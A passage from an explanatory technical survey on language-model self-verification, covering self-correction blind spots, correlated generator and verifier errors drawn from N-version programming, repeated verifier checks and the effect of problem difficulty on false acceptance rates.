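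Even so, Gemma did not always stick to an answer it had accepted. When the researchers next asked it for the correct answer, it replaced 27% of the wrong answers of its own that it had just accepted, compared with 97% of those it had rejected. In both cases, only about a third of the replacements were right. When it replaced wrong answers from GPT-4o, 83% to 89% of the replacements were right, because it already had the correct answer to most of those questions. Missing knowledge limits a model's ability to give a better answer more than its ability to reject a wrong one.

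### The same error in the user's message

If a model misses an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because the error is plausible, it should miss that error no matter who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message. In the first case, Tsui wrote the beginning of the reply, including the error, and the model continued it. In the second, the user's message contained the question and the error, and the model wrote a new reply.

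The "blind spot" compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (share right with the error in the reply) / (share right with the error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means that it makes no difference whether the error is in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. When errors were planted in school mathematics solutions, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time if the error was in its own reply and 65.2% if it was in the user's message, a blind spot of 0.97.

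The benchmark has three sets of errors: 286 trivial mistakes, such as "1 + 1 = 3"; 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake; and 448 solutions with errors that language models made on their own. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

| Errors | Right, error in reply | Right, error in user's message | Right, error in reply followed by "Wait" |
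|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial mistakes | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Planted in school mathematics | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| From other models' solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The models clearly could recover from many errors that they left standing in their own replies. But the 64.5% blind spot is not a false acceptance rate, because nobody asked the models to check anything and they were scored on final answers, not verdicts. When the error is in the user's message, a model can also succeed by ignoring it and solving the problem itself. The two cases differ in more than apparent authorship, since a user's message calls for a reply, whereas a reply that already contains an answer may end there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these differences and makes claims only about conversational role.

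### Errors the model made itself

The planted errors were chosen to test position, so they reveal little about errors that come from a model's own gaps. To study those, Tsui took mistakes that three small models (Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models) had made on mathematics and factual questions, and put each one in a user's message to the model that made it. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

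When errors appeared in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B, for example, corrected 58% to 90% of the benchmark's errors but only 5% to 6% of its own. So it could not fix most of its own errors, whether they appeared in the user's message or in its own. Its own errors may come from harder questions, which would account for some of the difference. The models may also have recognised more of their errors but failed to find the right answer, which this score would count as failure.

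Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. This range shows that position matters for some natural errors, but it gives no reason to think that moving a model's errors into a user's message would remove most of them.

### What "Wait" changes

Adding the word "Wait" after an error in the model's reply reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words supply no information about the problem, so their effect is further evidence that the models had an ability they weren't using.

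Tsui traces this blind spot to the examples that developers use to train models after pretraining. In five common collections of such examples, the typical response contained no words like "wait" or "however". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of these examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it had probably learned a habit of reconsidering rather than new facts. Reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot.

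At least two methods seem to trigger that habit. Tsui calculated the average difference between a model's activations when an error was in its own reply and when the same error was in the user's message. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the user-message state raised its success on the school mathematics errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" worked better but barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must act mainly through another mechanism.

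Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model change a correct answer. A word that made the model treat every answer as wrong would also score well here.

### Asking for a check in both cases

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran an experiment closer to self-verification, because they told the model to audit the work in every condition. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own earlier reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user's message, a calculator tool's output or a block of stored memory. They then counted how often the model explicitly named and rejected the claim.

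The tests covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 items each. In ten of these, repeating the claim in at least one position outside the model's own reasoning, such as stored memory or a user's message, significantly raised the rejection rate, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of the false claims in its own mathematical reasoning but 87% of those repeated as stored memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93%. Some reasoning models still had room to improve. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 53% to 83% when the claim appeared in memory, but putting it in a user's message made almost no difference.

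Some of this gain may come from drawing the model's attention to the claim. In the baseline condition, the false claim was one line among others. In the other conditions, the model saw it a second time, on its own, next to the instruction to audit. Chen and colleagues tested one model with neutral markers around the repeated claim and found that setting the claim apart helped even without a role label, and that adding the label helped further.

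The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the higher rejection rates did not make their final answers more accurate. A model can therefore fail to flag a mistake in the reasoning without accepting a wrong final answer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) extends the pattern to ratings, reporting that models rate the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own.

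### When a fresh context should help

A fresh context hides the earlier reasoning and usually moves the answer into the user's message, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge or habits. The explanations therefore make different predictions.

| Why the error passes | Should a fresh context help? |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact or has learned a false one | No |
| The answer itself looks plausible | No, unless the earlier reasoning made it look better |
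| The error is in the model's own reply | Yes |
| The earlier reasoning anchors the verdict | Yes |
| The model repeats the same faulty procedure | No |

An and colleagues met both kinds of problem while developing QED. When one session writes a proof and then verifies it, the proof strategy is still in its context, and the model tends to accept its own arguments. They call this "context contamination". Their earliest attempts avoided it by using separate calls, but the verifier still missed some flaws. They attribute these misses to reasoning tendencies the two calls shared.

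This is an observation from development, reported without counts, and An and colleagues did not compare it with how well the same model found flaws in another model's proofs. The flaws may just have been hard to find. Using the same model also does not make failure inevitable, since the finished system succeeded. An and colleagues had also found that a single verifier told to check everything at once tended to miss critical problems, so they divided the work into separate stages, which changed the procedure as well as the context.

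Song's experiment with planted errors offers little support for the idea that earlier reasoning makes a model's review much worse. A fresh session that also received the original request scored 23.8% on F1, no better than a single review in the original session. Reviewers found fewer than 30% of the errors in every condition, with or without the earlier conversation.

Position and anchoring also can't explain most of the false acceptance rates measured for final answers. Jin and colleagues' verifiers and Gemma all judged their answers without seeing any earlier reasoning, and still accepted about 70% of the wrong ones. Missing knowledge, plausibility and repeated procedures are therefore likelier causes. Checking within the original conversation may add further errors, particularly in models that have not learned to stop and reconsider.

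## What does correlation cost, and can repeated checks make up for it?

A model can check answers well on most problems and still approve most of its own errors. This can happen because its errors cluster on certain problems, and those may also be the problems where it tends to accept wrong answers.

### The covariance term

For a problem x, let W(x) be the chance that the generator answers wrongly, and A(x) the chance that the verifier accepts the answer if it is wrong. The chance of an accepted error on that problem is W(x)A(x). Averaged over all problems, with E for the average,

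E[WA] = E[W]E[A] + Cov(W, A).

This follows from the definition of covariance as the average of (W − E[W])(A − E[A]). Multiplying out the brackets leaves E[WA] − E[W]E[A]. The covariance is positive when problems with a high W also tend to have a high A.

Dividing by E[W], the share of all answers that are wrong, gives the false acceptance rate:

F = E[WA] / E[W] = E[A] + Cov(W, A) / E[W].

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems, of which 800 are easy for it and 200 are hard.

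| | Problems | W | A | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 |
| Hard | 200 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 120 | 84 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.16 (average) | 0.22 (average) | 160 | 88 |

If W and A were unrelated, accepted errors would make up 0.16 × 0.22, or 3.5%, of all answers. They actually make up 8.8%, and the difference is the covariance of W and A, 0.053. The false acceptance rate is therefore 88 out of 160, or 55%, although A averages only 22%.

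The rate would be 22% if the verifier were given one typical wrong answer to every problem, but it is 55% on the model's own errors because they come mostly from the hard problems.

A selection effect that works the same way can make stronger models approve a larger share of their errors. A weaker generator that gets 50% of the easy problems and 90% of the hard ones wrong makes 580 errors. With A unchanged, the verifier accepts 166 of them, or 29%. The stronger generator has fewer accepted errors (88) but a much higher false acceptance rate.

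Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured such a rise with GPT-4o mini as a fixed verifier on school mathematics. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. They attribute the rise to stronger models making subtler errors, which would raise A in the formula. A shift towards harder problems could also produce the rise without changing A, by giving more weight to the problems where A was already high. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

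Neither explanation requires the verifier to favour its own answers. An own-error effect would raise A on each problem when the same model generates and verifies the answers. Using a different verifier could remove that effect, but the covariance could still be positive if the same problems are hard for both models.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers worked out this reasoning for software in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program to the same specification. A system then runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, a majority will very rarely fail at once.

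Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that condition is hard to meet. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that fail on input x. Two versions picked at random fail together with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

This is the covariance formula when both functions are the same, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The versions fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% they would if independent, even though neither coin influences the other.

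Correlated failures remain a problem even when programs rarely fail. In one of the invented populations, 99% of inputs cause no failures at all, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, but two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independence implies. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula gives five.

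On an input where more than half of the possible programs fail, adding versions to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the system is most reliable with seven versions, and adding more makes it less reliable.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions written with different methods, for which different inputs may be difficult. The variance then becomes a covariance, as it is for W and A, and this covariance can be negative if each method does well on inputs where the other does badly.

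### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment on this question. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

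The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that this would happen on about 127 inputs if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

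Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a line, all overlooked the same one of the two ways the points can be arranged. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either fault.

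Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, objected that the programmers had used no proper development method and had tested too little. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had concluded only that their programs did not fail independently. They also pointed to a NASA study that reached the same conclusion using 20 programs written with a more controlled method.

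The reply adds that many joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. Versions can therefore fail together without sharing a mistake, because an input can be difficult in more than one way. Similarly, a verifier can accept a wrong answer by making a different mistake from the generator's on the same hard problem.

Redundancy still reduced failures. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for groups of three, a 17-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for groups of three would have been about 0.000001.

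*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Each of 23 models wrote a program in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs took the same shortcut. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through the three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them.

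Majority votes among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the original average, and the other 47 averaged only 173. Voting was very good at removing that program's unusual errors but less effective against the shared shortcut, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Asking the same verifier again

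The simplest way to add redundancy to self-verification is to have the same model check an answer several times and accept it only if it passes every time. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works out how reliable the accepted answers are.

Let α be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer in one check. If the checks of that answer are independent of each other, it passes k of them with probability αᵏ. But α differs from one wrong answer to the next, so the share of all wrong answers that pass k checks is the average

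mₖ = E[αᵏ],

which statisticians call the k-th moment of α. Suppose for now that right answers always pass. The true acceptance rate is then 1 and the false acceptance rate is mₖ, so with a solve rate of s, the reliability, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right, is

rₖ = s / [s + (1 − s)mₖ].

If every wrong answer had the same α, mₖ would be αᵏ, and errors would disappear quickly. If α varies between wrong answers, mₖ is larger for the same average α when there are two or more checks. For two checks, m₂ is the square of the average α plus the variance of α, which is Eckhardt and Lee's formula again.

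Han measures the variation by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer,

ρ = Var(α) / [ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)],

where ᾱ is the average of α. This is 0 if all wrong answers are equally easy to catch. It is 1 if the verifier always accepts some and always rejects the rest. A verifier that gives the same verdict every time, such as one using P(True) with a fixed prompt and cut-off, has a correlation of 1, so asking it again adds nothing.

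Han's main example has a solve rate of 0.5, an average α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3. It assumes that α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here a = 0.7 and b = 1.63. The moments are then a simple product:

mₖ = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

The first five factors are 0.30, 0.51, 0.62, 0.69 and 0.74, and their product, m₅, is 0.049. The reliability after five checks is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049), or 0.953. If the checks were independent, m₅ would be 0.3⁵, or 0.0024, and the reliability would be 0.998. The failure rate is about 20 times what it would be with independent checks.

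| Checks | Wrong answers left of 1,000 | Same, if independent | Reliability | Same, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 153 | 90 | 0.867 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 95 | 27 | 0.913 | 0.974 |
| 5 | 49 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 18 | under 1 | 0.982 | 0.99999 |

The factors in the product rise over repeated checks. The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers, the second accepts 51% of those that passed the first, and the fifth accepts 74% of those that passed the first four. Each check removes mostly the errors that the verifier catches easily, so the remaining errors are harder to catch. Han calls this a survivorship effect.

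In this example, it takes 37 correlated checks to match the reliability of five independent ones. Each additional independent check would divide the remaining errors by 3.3, whereas the operator eventually has to double the number of correlated checks to divide the errors by about 3.1.

### Errors that always pass

The beta distribution assumes that every error has some chance of being caught, however small. If the verifier accepts a share B of the wrong answers every time, then mₖ can never fall below B, and the reliability can never rise above

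s / [s + (1 − s)B].

When B is 10%, the ceiling is 0.91 at a solve rate of 0.5 and 0.71 at a solve rate of 0.2. More checks by the same verifier don't change either ceiling.

An error that passes almost every check has nearly the same effect as one that always passes. If the verifier accepts an error 97% of the time, repeated checks will catch it eventually, but it has an 86% chance of passing five in a row.

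### When another check does harm

Real verifiers also reject right answers, and each check gives them another chance to do so. Let β be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular right answer. The reliability becomes

rₖ = sE[βᵏ] / {sE[βᵏ] + (1 − s)E[αᵏ]}.

Han keeps the same wrong answers as before and adds right answers that the verifier accepts 67% of the time on average. A single check accepts right answers 2.2 times as often as wrong ones, which raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.69. The reliability peaks at 0.787 after five checks, then falls to 0.751 after ten and 0.623 after 20. The independence formula gives almost 1 after 20 checks.

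The reversal comes from a second survivor effect. Among the answers that have passed five checks, the sixth accepts 77.7% of the wrong ones but only 76.5% of the right ones, so the share of right answers falls slightly. In the long run, the outcome depends on which group has more answers that pass almost every time. In this example, the verifier eventually rejects nearly every right answer, while a few wrong answers hardly ever fail. After 20 checks, only about 1% of the right answers are left.

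If the system keeps generating new answers until one passes, false rejections still make it less accurate, whereas Han suggests they only make it slower. Five checks let through about 18% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so by the formula above, a system with a solve rate of 0.5 would return a right answer 79% of the time. If right answers always passed, it would do so 95% of the time.

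### Repeated checks of real proofs

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used an all-accept rule on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model wrote a proof, looked for errors and revised it, and the system accepted the proof only if it passed five checks in a row. With each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5), the system solved five of the six problems.

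Huang and Yang did not measure how often the verifier was wrong. They write that it seldom missed a critical error, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed. This holds for an error that passes each check 30% of the time, which has a 0.2% chance of passing five checks, but not for one that passes 95% of the time, which has a 77% chance of passing all five.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested repeated checking on Olympiad-level proofs. They accepted a proof only if none of 12 checks found a flaw. Their score was the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Repeated checking raised this score from 0.78 to 0.87 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.52 to 0.77 for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B.

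Majority voting over the same kind of checks made almost no difference. If a verifier has a 30% chance of noticing an error in each check, and checks of the same proof are independent, it will notice the error in a majority of 11 checks only 8% of the time, but in at least one of 12 checks 99% of the time. Voting makes the verifier's usual verdict more likely, and when an error is subtle, the verifier usually accepts the proof.

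The stricter rule also rejected more of the proofs that human graders had marked as correct, especially with weaker models. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of these rejections for each of several models, all from a version of the method that checks parts of the proof separately. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 objections were nonsense. With GPT-5-mini, four were nonsense and ten pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed.

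The version that checks parts separately starts with the whole proof, then checks each half and then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini it scored 0.85, close to the 0.87 from 12 checks of the whole proof, with about a fifth of the computation. It needs less computation partly because it stops early, and probably also because checks of different parts repeat each other less than 12 readings of the same text.

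Correlation also limited the rule used by Kong and colleagues, which accepted a proof only if all eight checks accepted it. The rule still let through most of the invalid proofs that a single check had accepted.

### Measuring the correlation

An operator can estimate ρ by checking each wrong answer twice. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of a model's wrong answers in a single check and 50% in both of two checks. If the checks were independent, it would accept 36% both times. The variance of α is therefore 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14, and the correlation is 0.14/(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.58. Han stresses that the answers must be the generator's own errors, because a verifier may do much better on errors from other sources.

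The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated two verifiers, one that always accepted 10% of the wrong answers and one that accepted the same 10% with probability 0.97. Their ceilings are 0.91 and 1. The results looked nearly identical with five checks per answer but were clearly different with 50.

All of Han's tests use simulated data. In one, a model fitted to eight checks per answer predicted a reliability of 0.954 after five checks, close to the true value of 0.953. This shows that the method can recover the right values when verdicts behave as the theory assumes, but not that real verdicts behave that way. The correlation of 0.3 in the main example is also assumed, not measured.

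The theory also assumes that the checks are exchangeable, which means that their order makes no difference and that one number, α, describes how likely each is to accept a given answer. This assumption fits separate runs of the same verifier with the same prompt, but not a verifier that sees its earlier verdicts or a series of checks with different prompts, models or tools. When the prompts, models or tools differ, each check needs its own chance of accepting a given answer, and the result depends on how those chances vary together.

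Han's main recommendation is that operators whose checks are highly correlated stop adding more and use a different kind of verifier, such as another model family or a tool that runs code. The reasoning is sound, because an error that always passes one verifier may fail another. But the formulas cannot predict how much a given switch would help, and Ron and colleagues' programs show that different models can make the same mistake.

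## Are more wrong answers accepted on the hardest problems?

The evidence is mixed on whether models are more likely to accept a wrong answer when the problem is harder. In the largest study of the question, two reasoning models were, but the other models showed no consistent trend. If a model does accept wrong answers more often on the problems it usually gets wrong, it will accept more of its own errors than its average record as a verifier suggests. Even if it doesn't, a larger share of the answers it accepts on harder problems will be false, because there are more wrong answers to accept.

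### When only the problems get harder

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of difficulty. The table shows its verdicts on 100 answers at each of three solve rates. The overall acceptance rate is the share of all answers, right or wrong, that the verifier accepts.

| Solve rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False acceptance rate | Overall acceptance rate | False share of accepted answers |
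|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 78% | 8% |
| 50% | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 30% | 36% | 75% |

At a solve rate of 10%, three quarters of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong, even though it rejects most answers and so may look more careful than it did on the easy problems. The check still helps a little, since without it 90% of the answers would be wrong.

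Written as odds, the earlier formula for the false share becomes

(1 − s)/s × F/T,

where s is the solve rate and F and T are the false and true acceptance rates. The first factor depends only on the generator, and it grows 36-fold when the solve rate drops from 80% to 10%. To keep the false share at 8%, the verifier would have to reduce its false acceptance rate from 30% to 0.8% without rejecting any more right answers.

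### Fifteen models checking one another

A study must measure how the verifier judges right and wrong answers separately to show how difficulty affects the verifier itself. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. It used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 language-based reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks.

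Each of the 15 models answered every problem 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average solve rate across all the models. Every model then judged eight of each model's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. The judging model wrote an explanation before its verdict and had no reference answer.

The models accepted fewer right answers as the problems got harder, in all three subject areas. How often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Both results held up in mathematics when the researchers used two other prompts or a larger verifier, Qwen3-235B. They also held up when the researchers estimated difficulty without an answer key, from how much a small model's answers varied.

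A verifier can get worse on hard problems even if its false acceptance rate stays the same. Suppose its true acceptance rate falls from 90% to 60% while its false acceptance rate stays at 30%. Its sensitivity, d′, then falls from 1.81 to 0.78, so it is much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its cut-off has also become stricter, which keeps the false acceptance rate from rising. At a solve rate of 10%, accepting fewer right answers raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 75% to 82%.

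### Right answers that fail the check

Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are checking. On hard problems, their own answer is more likely to be wrong, and they may then reject a right answer because it differs from theirs.

In one of the study's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o correctly counted two of the six balls as working, but gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected a correct solution.

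Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 right answers from each difficulty group. The mistakes became more common as difficulty increased, and in the hard group they appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. The other rejections must have had different causes, or mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

Some of these rejections may also have been justified. Studies like this one count a solution as right if its final answer matches the reference, but a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes a manual check of one model's solutions to 100 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share with faulty reasoning was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest.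 (The paper calls such solutions "false positives", although no verifier had accepted them.) With only 20 problems per level, the percentages are rough, but labels based on final answers seem less reliable on hard problems.

### What re-solving does to wrong answers

A simple model shows why a verifier's own mistakes might affect right answers much more than wrong ones. Suppose the verifier always solves the problem itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let v be the chance that the verifier solves the problem, and m the chance that, when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Then

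T = v and F = (1 − v)m.

If the answer can be any number, two different models may rarely make the same mistake. Suppose v is the chance that the verifier solves the problem correctly, and m, the chance that its wrong answer matches the wrong answer it is checking, is 5%. A drop in v from 90% to 20% then lowers true acceptance by 70 percentage points but raises false acceptance only from 0.5% to 4%. Real verifiers accept far more wrong answers than that, so they must not be relying on matching alone. They also follow the reasoning they are given and sometimes accept it when it is wrong.

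Matching can make verdicts worse than chance when there are few possible answers. The verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below 50% on hard language-reasoning problems, some of which have only three options. A verifier that always chooses a wrong option rejects every right answer. With three options, it also accepts half of the wrong answers, because it chooses the same wrong option as the generator half the time. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%. With ten options, matches are rarer, and the same calculation gives 44%. The paper describes the verifier as rejecting a wrong answer when both models choose the same wrong option, but this reasoning requires them to choose different ones.

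In self-verification, m can be much larger, because a model often repeats its own mistakes, as Jin and colleagues found with medical images. Suppose that when a model errs again on a problem, it gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time. The formula then gives a false acceptance rate of 16% on a problem the model solves 80% of the time, and 72% on one it solves 10% of the time.

But a model may also give a different wrong answer on each attempt at a hard problem. If its wrong answers match each other only 10% of the time, false acceptance at a solve rate of 10% is 9%. Greater difficulty can therefore raise or lower the rate, depending on whether the model repeats one wrong answer or gives different ones. The study by Zhou and colleagues does not measure this for self-verification, because it pools the errors of all 15 generators.

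### Verifiers that reason at length

The main experiment used models without extended reasoning. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in a mode where they reason at length before giving a verdict. As problems got harder, these verifiers accepted fewer right answers, like the other models, but they also accepted more wrong answers in all three subject areas, which the others did not.

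Extended reasoning seems to help a verifier catch errors mainly on problems within its ability. This may be because a reasoning model works through the problem more thoroughly, so its verdict depends more on whether that work succeeds. The study does not test this explanation, and two models from one family are limited evidence for a general rule. Still, leading models now commonly reason before answering, so this result may describe them better than the flat trend in the main experiment does.

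### Stronger generators make less obvious errors

The generator's strength had a larger effect on false acceptance than difficulty did. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all of the verifiers showed a similar pattern, as did the two reasoning models.

In this comparison, the researchers used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator and averaged the results over eight draws. Harder problems therefore cannot explain the rise, which makes subtler errors a likely reason for the similar rise that Rajput and colleagues found with GPT-4o mini as the verifier, although harder problems may have contributed there.

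In one problem, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose an odd prime, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36, or 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then also counted the odd sums and got 100%. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction, calculated 26/36 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people choose 2, but its reasoning was otherwise consistent and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had found the right one when it checked Llama's.

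The researchers tested this explanation by using GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These errors were less common in solutions from stronger generators.

Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the trend. If a reference answer is wrong, a strong model is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer. The study would count that answer as an error, even though a verifier would be right to accept it.

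More capable models show a similar pattern. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three at the task, than in solutions by the other two.

How much a check helps also depends on the generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B's initial accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma 2 27B's. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap narrowed to 2.5 points. The strongest generators gained little because GPT-4o rejected too few of their errors.

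### How difficulty gets mixed up with other causes

When a study pools errors from several generators, false acceptance can rise with difficulty even if difficulty itself has no effect. This could happen, for example, if a verifier accepts 30% of a weak model's errors and 80% of a strong model's at every difficulty level.

| | Weak model's errors | Strong model's errors | Errors accepted | False acceptance rate |
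|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 40 | 5 | 16 of 45 | 36% |
| Hard problems | 90 | 70 | 83 of 160 | 52% |

The rate rises because the strong model contributes a larger share of the errors on hard problems. A similar shift probably affects the difficulty comparison by Zhou and colleagues, since strong generators often give no wrong answers to easy problems. This shift would tend to raise the rate on harder problems, yet most verifiers showed no consistent rise. A given generator's errors may have been slightly easier to catch on harder problems, which would offset the shift.

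Testing one generator at a time avoids this, but errors on easy problems may still differ in kind from errors on hard ones. When a strong model fails on an easy problem, it may have made a slip that is easy to catch. It may also have been misled by something in the problem that will mislead it again when it checks its answer, or the reference answer may be wrong. The few errors on easy problems can therefore be easier or harder to detect than the many errors on hard ones.

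The acceptance rate also depends on how researchers obtain the wrong answers, because a verifier accepts plausible ones more readily, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma. If a test used simple planted errors for its easy problems and real errors from a strong model for its hard ones, the verifier would accept more wrong answers on the hard problems for reasons that had little to do with difficulty.

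### A model's own errors on three tests

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) comes closer to measuring how difficulty affects self-verification. It presents a method for training a model to solve a problem, judge its solution and try again if it rejects that solution, all within one reply. The paper reports counts of the verdicts three Llama models gave on their first solutions to three mathematics tests: MATH500 (500 problems), AMC23 (40 harder contest problems) and AIME24 (30 even harder problems). The table gives rates calculated from those counts.

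| Model and test | Solve rate | False acceptance rate | Overall acceptance rate | False share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH500 | 77% | 87% | 97% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, AMC23 | 53% | 84% | 93% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, AIME24 | 23% | 83% | 83% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 78% | 78% | 94% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AMC23 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AIME24 | 23% | 83% | 87% | 73% |
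| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 59% | 34% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC23 | 28% | 24% | 40% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME24 | 3% | 0% | 0% | None accepted |

For the two larger models, the false share rose from about a fifth on the easiest test to about three quarters on the hardest. Their false acceptance rates were high on every test but showed no consistent trend with difficulty. The smallest model accepted fewer of its errors as the tests got harder, and on AIME24 it rejected all 30 of its answers, including the only correct one.

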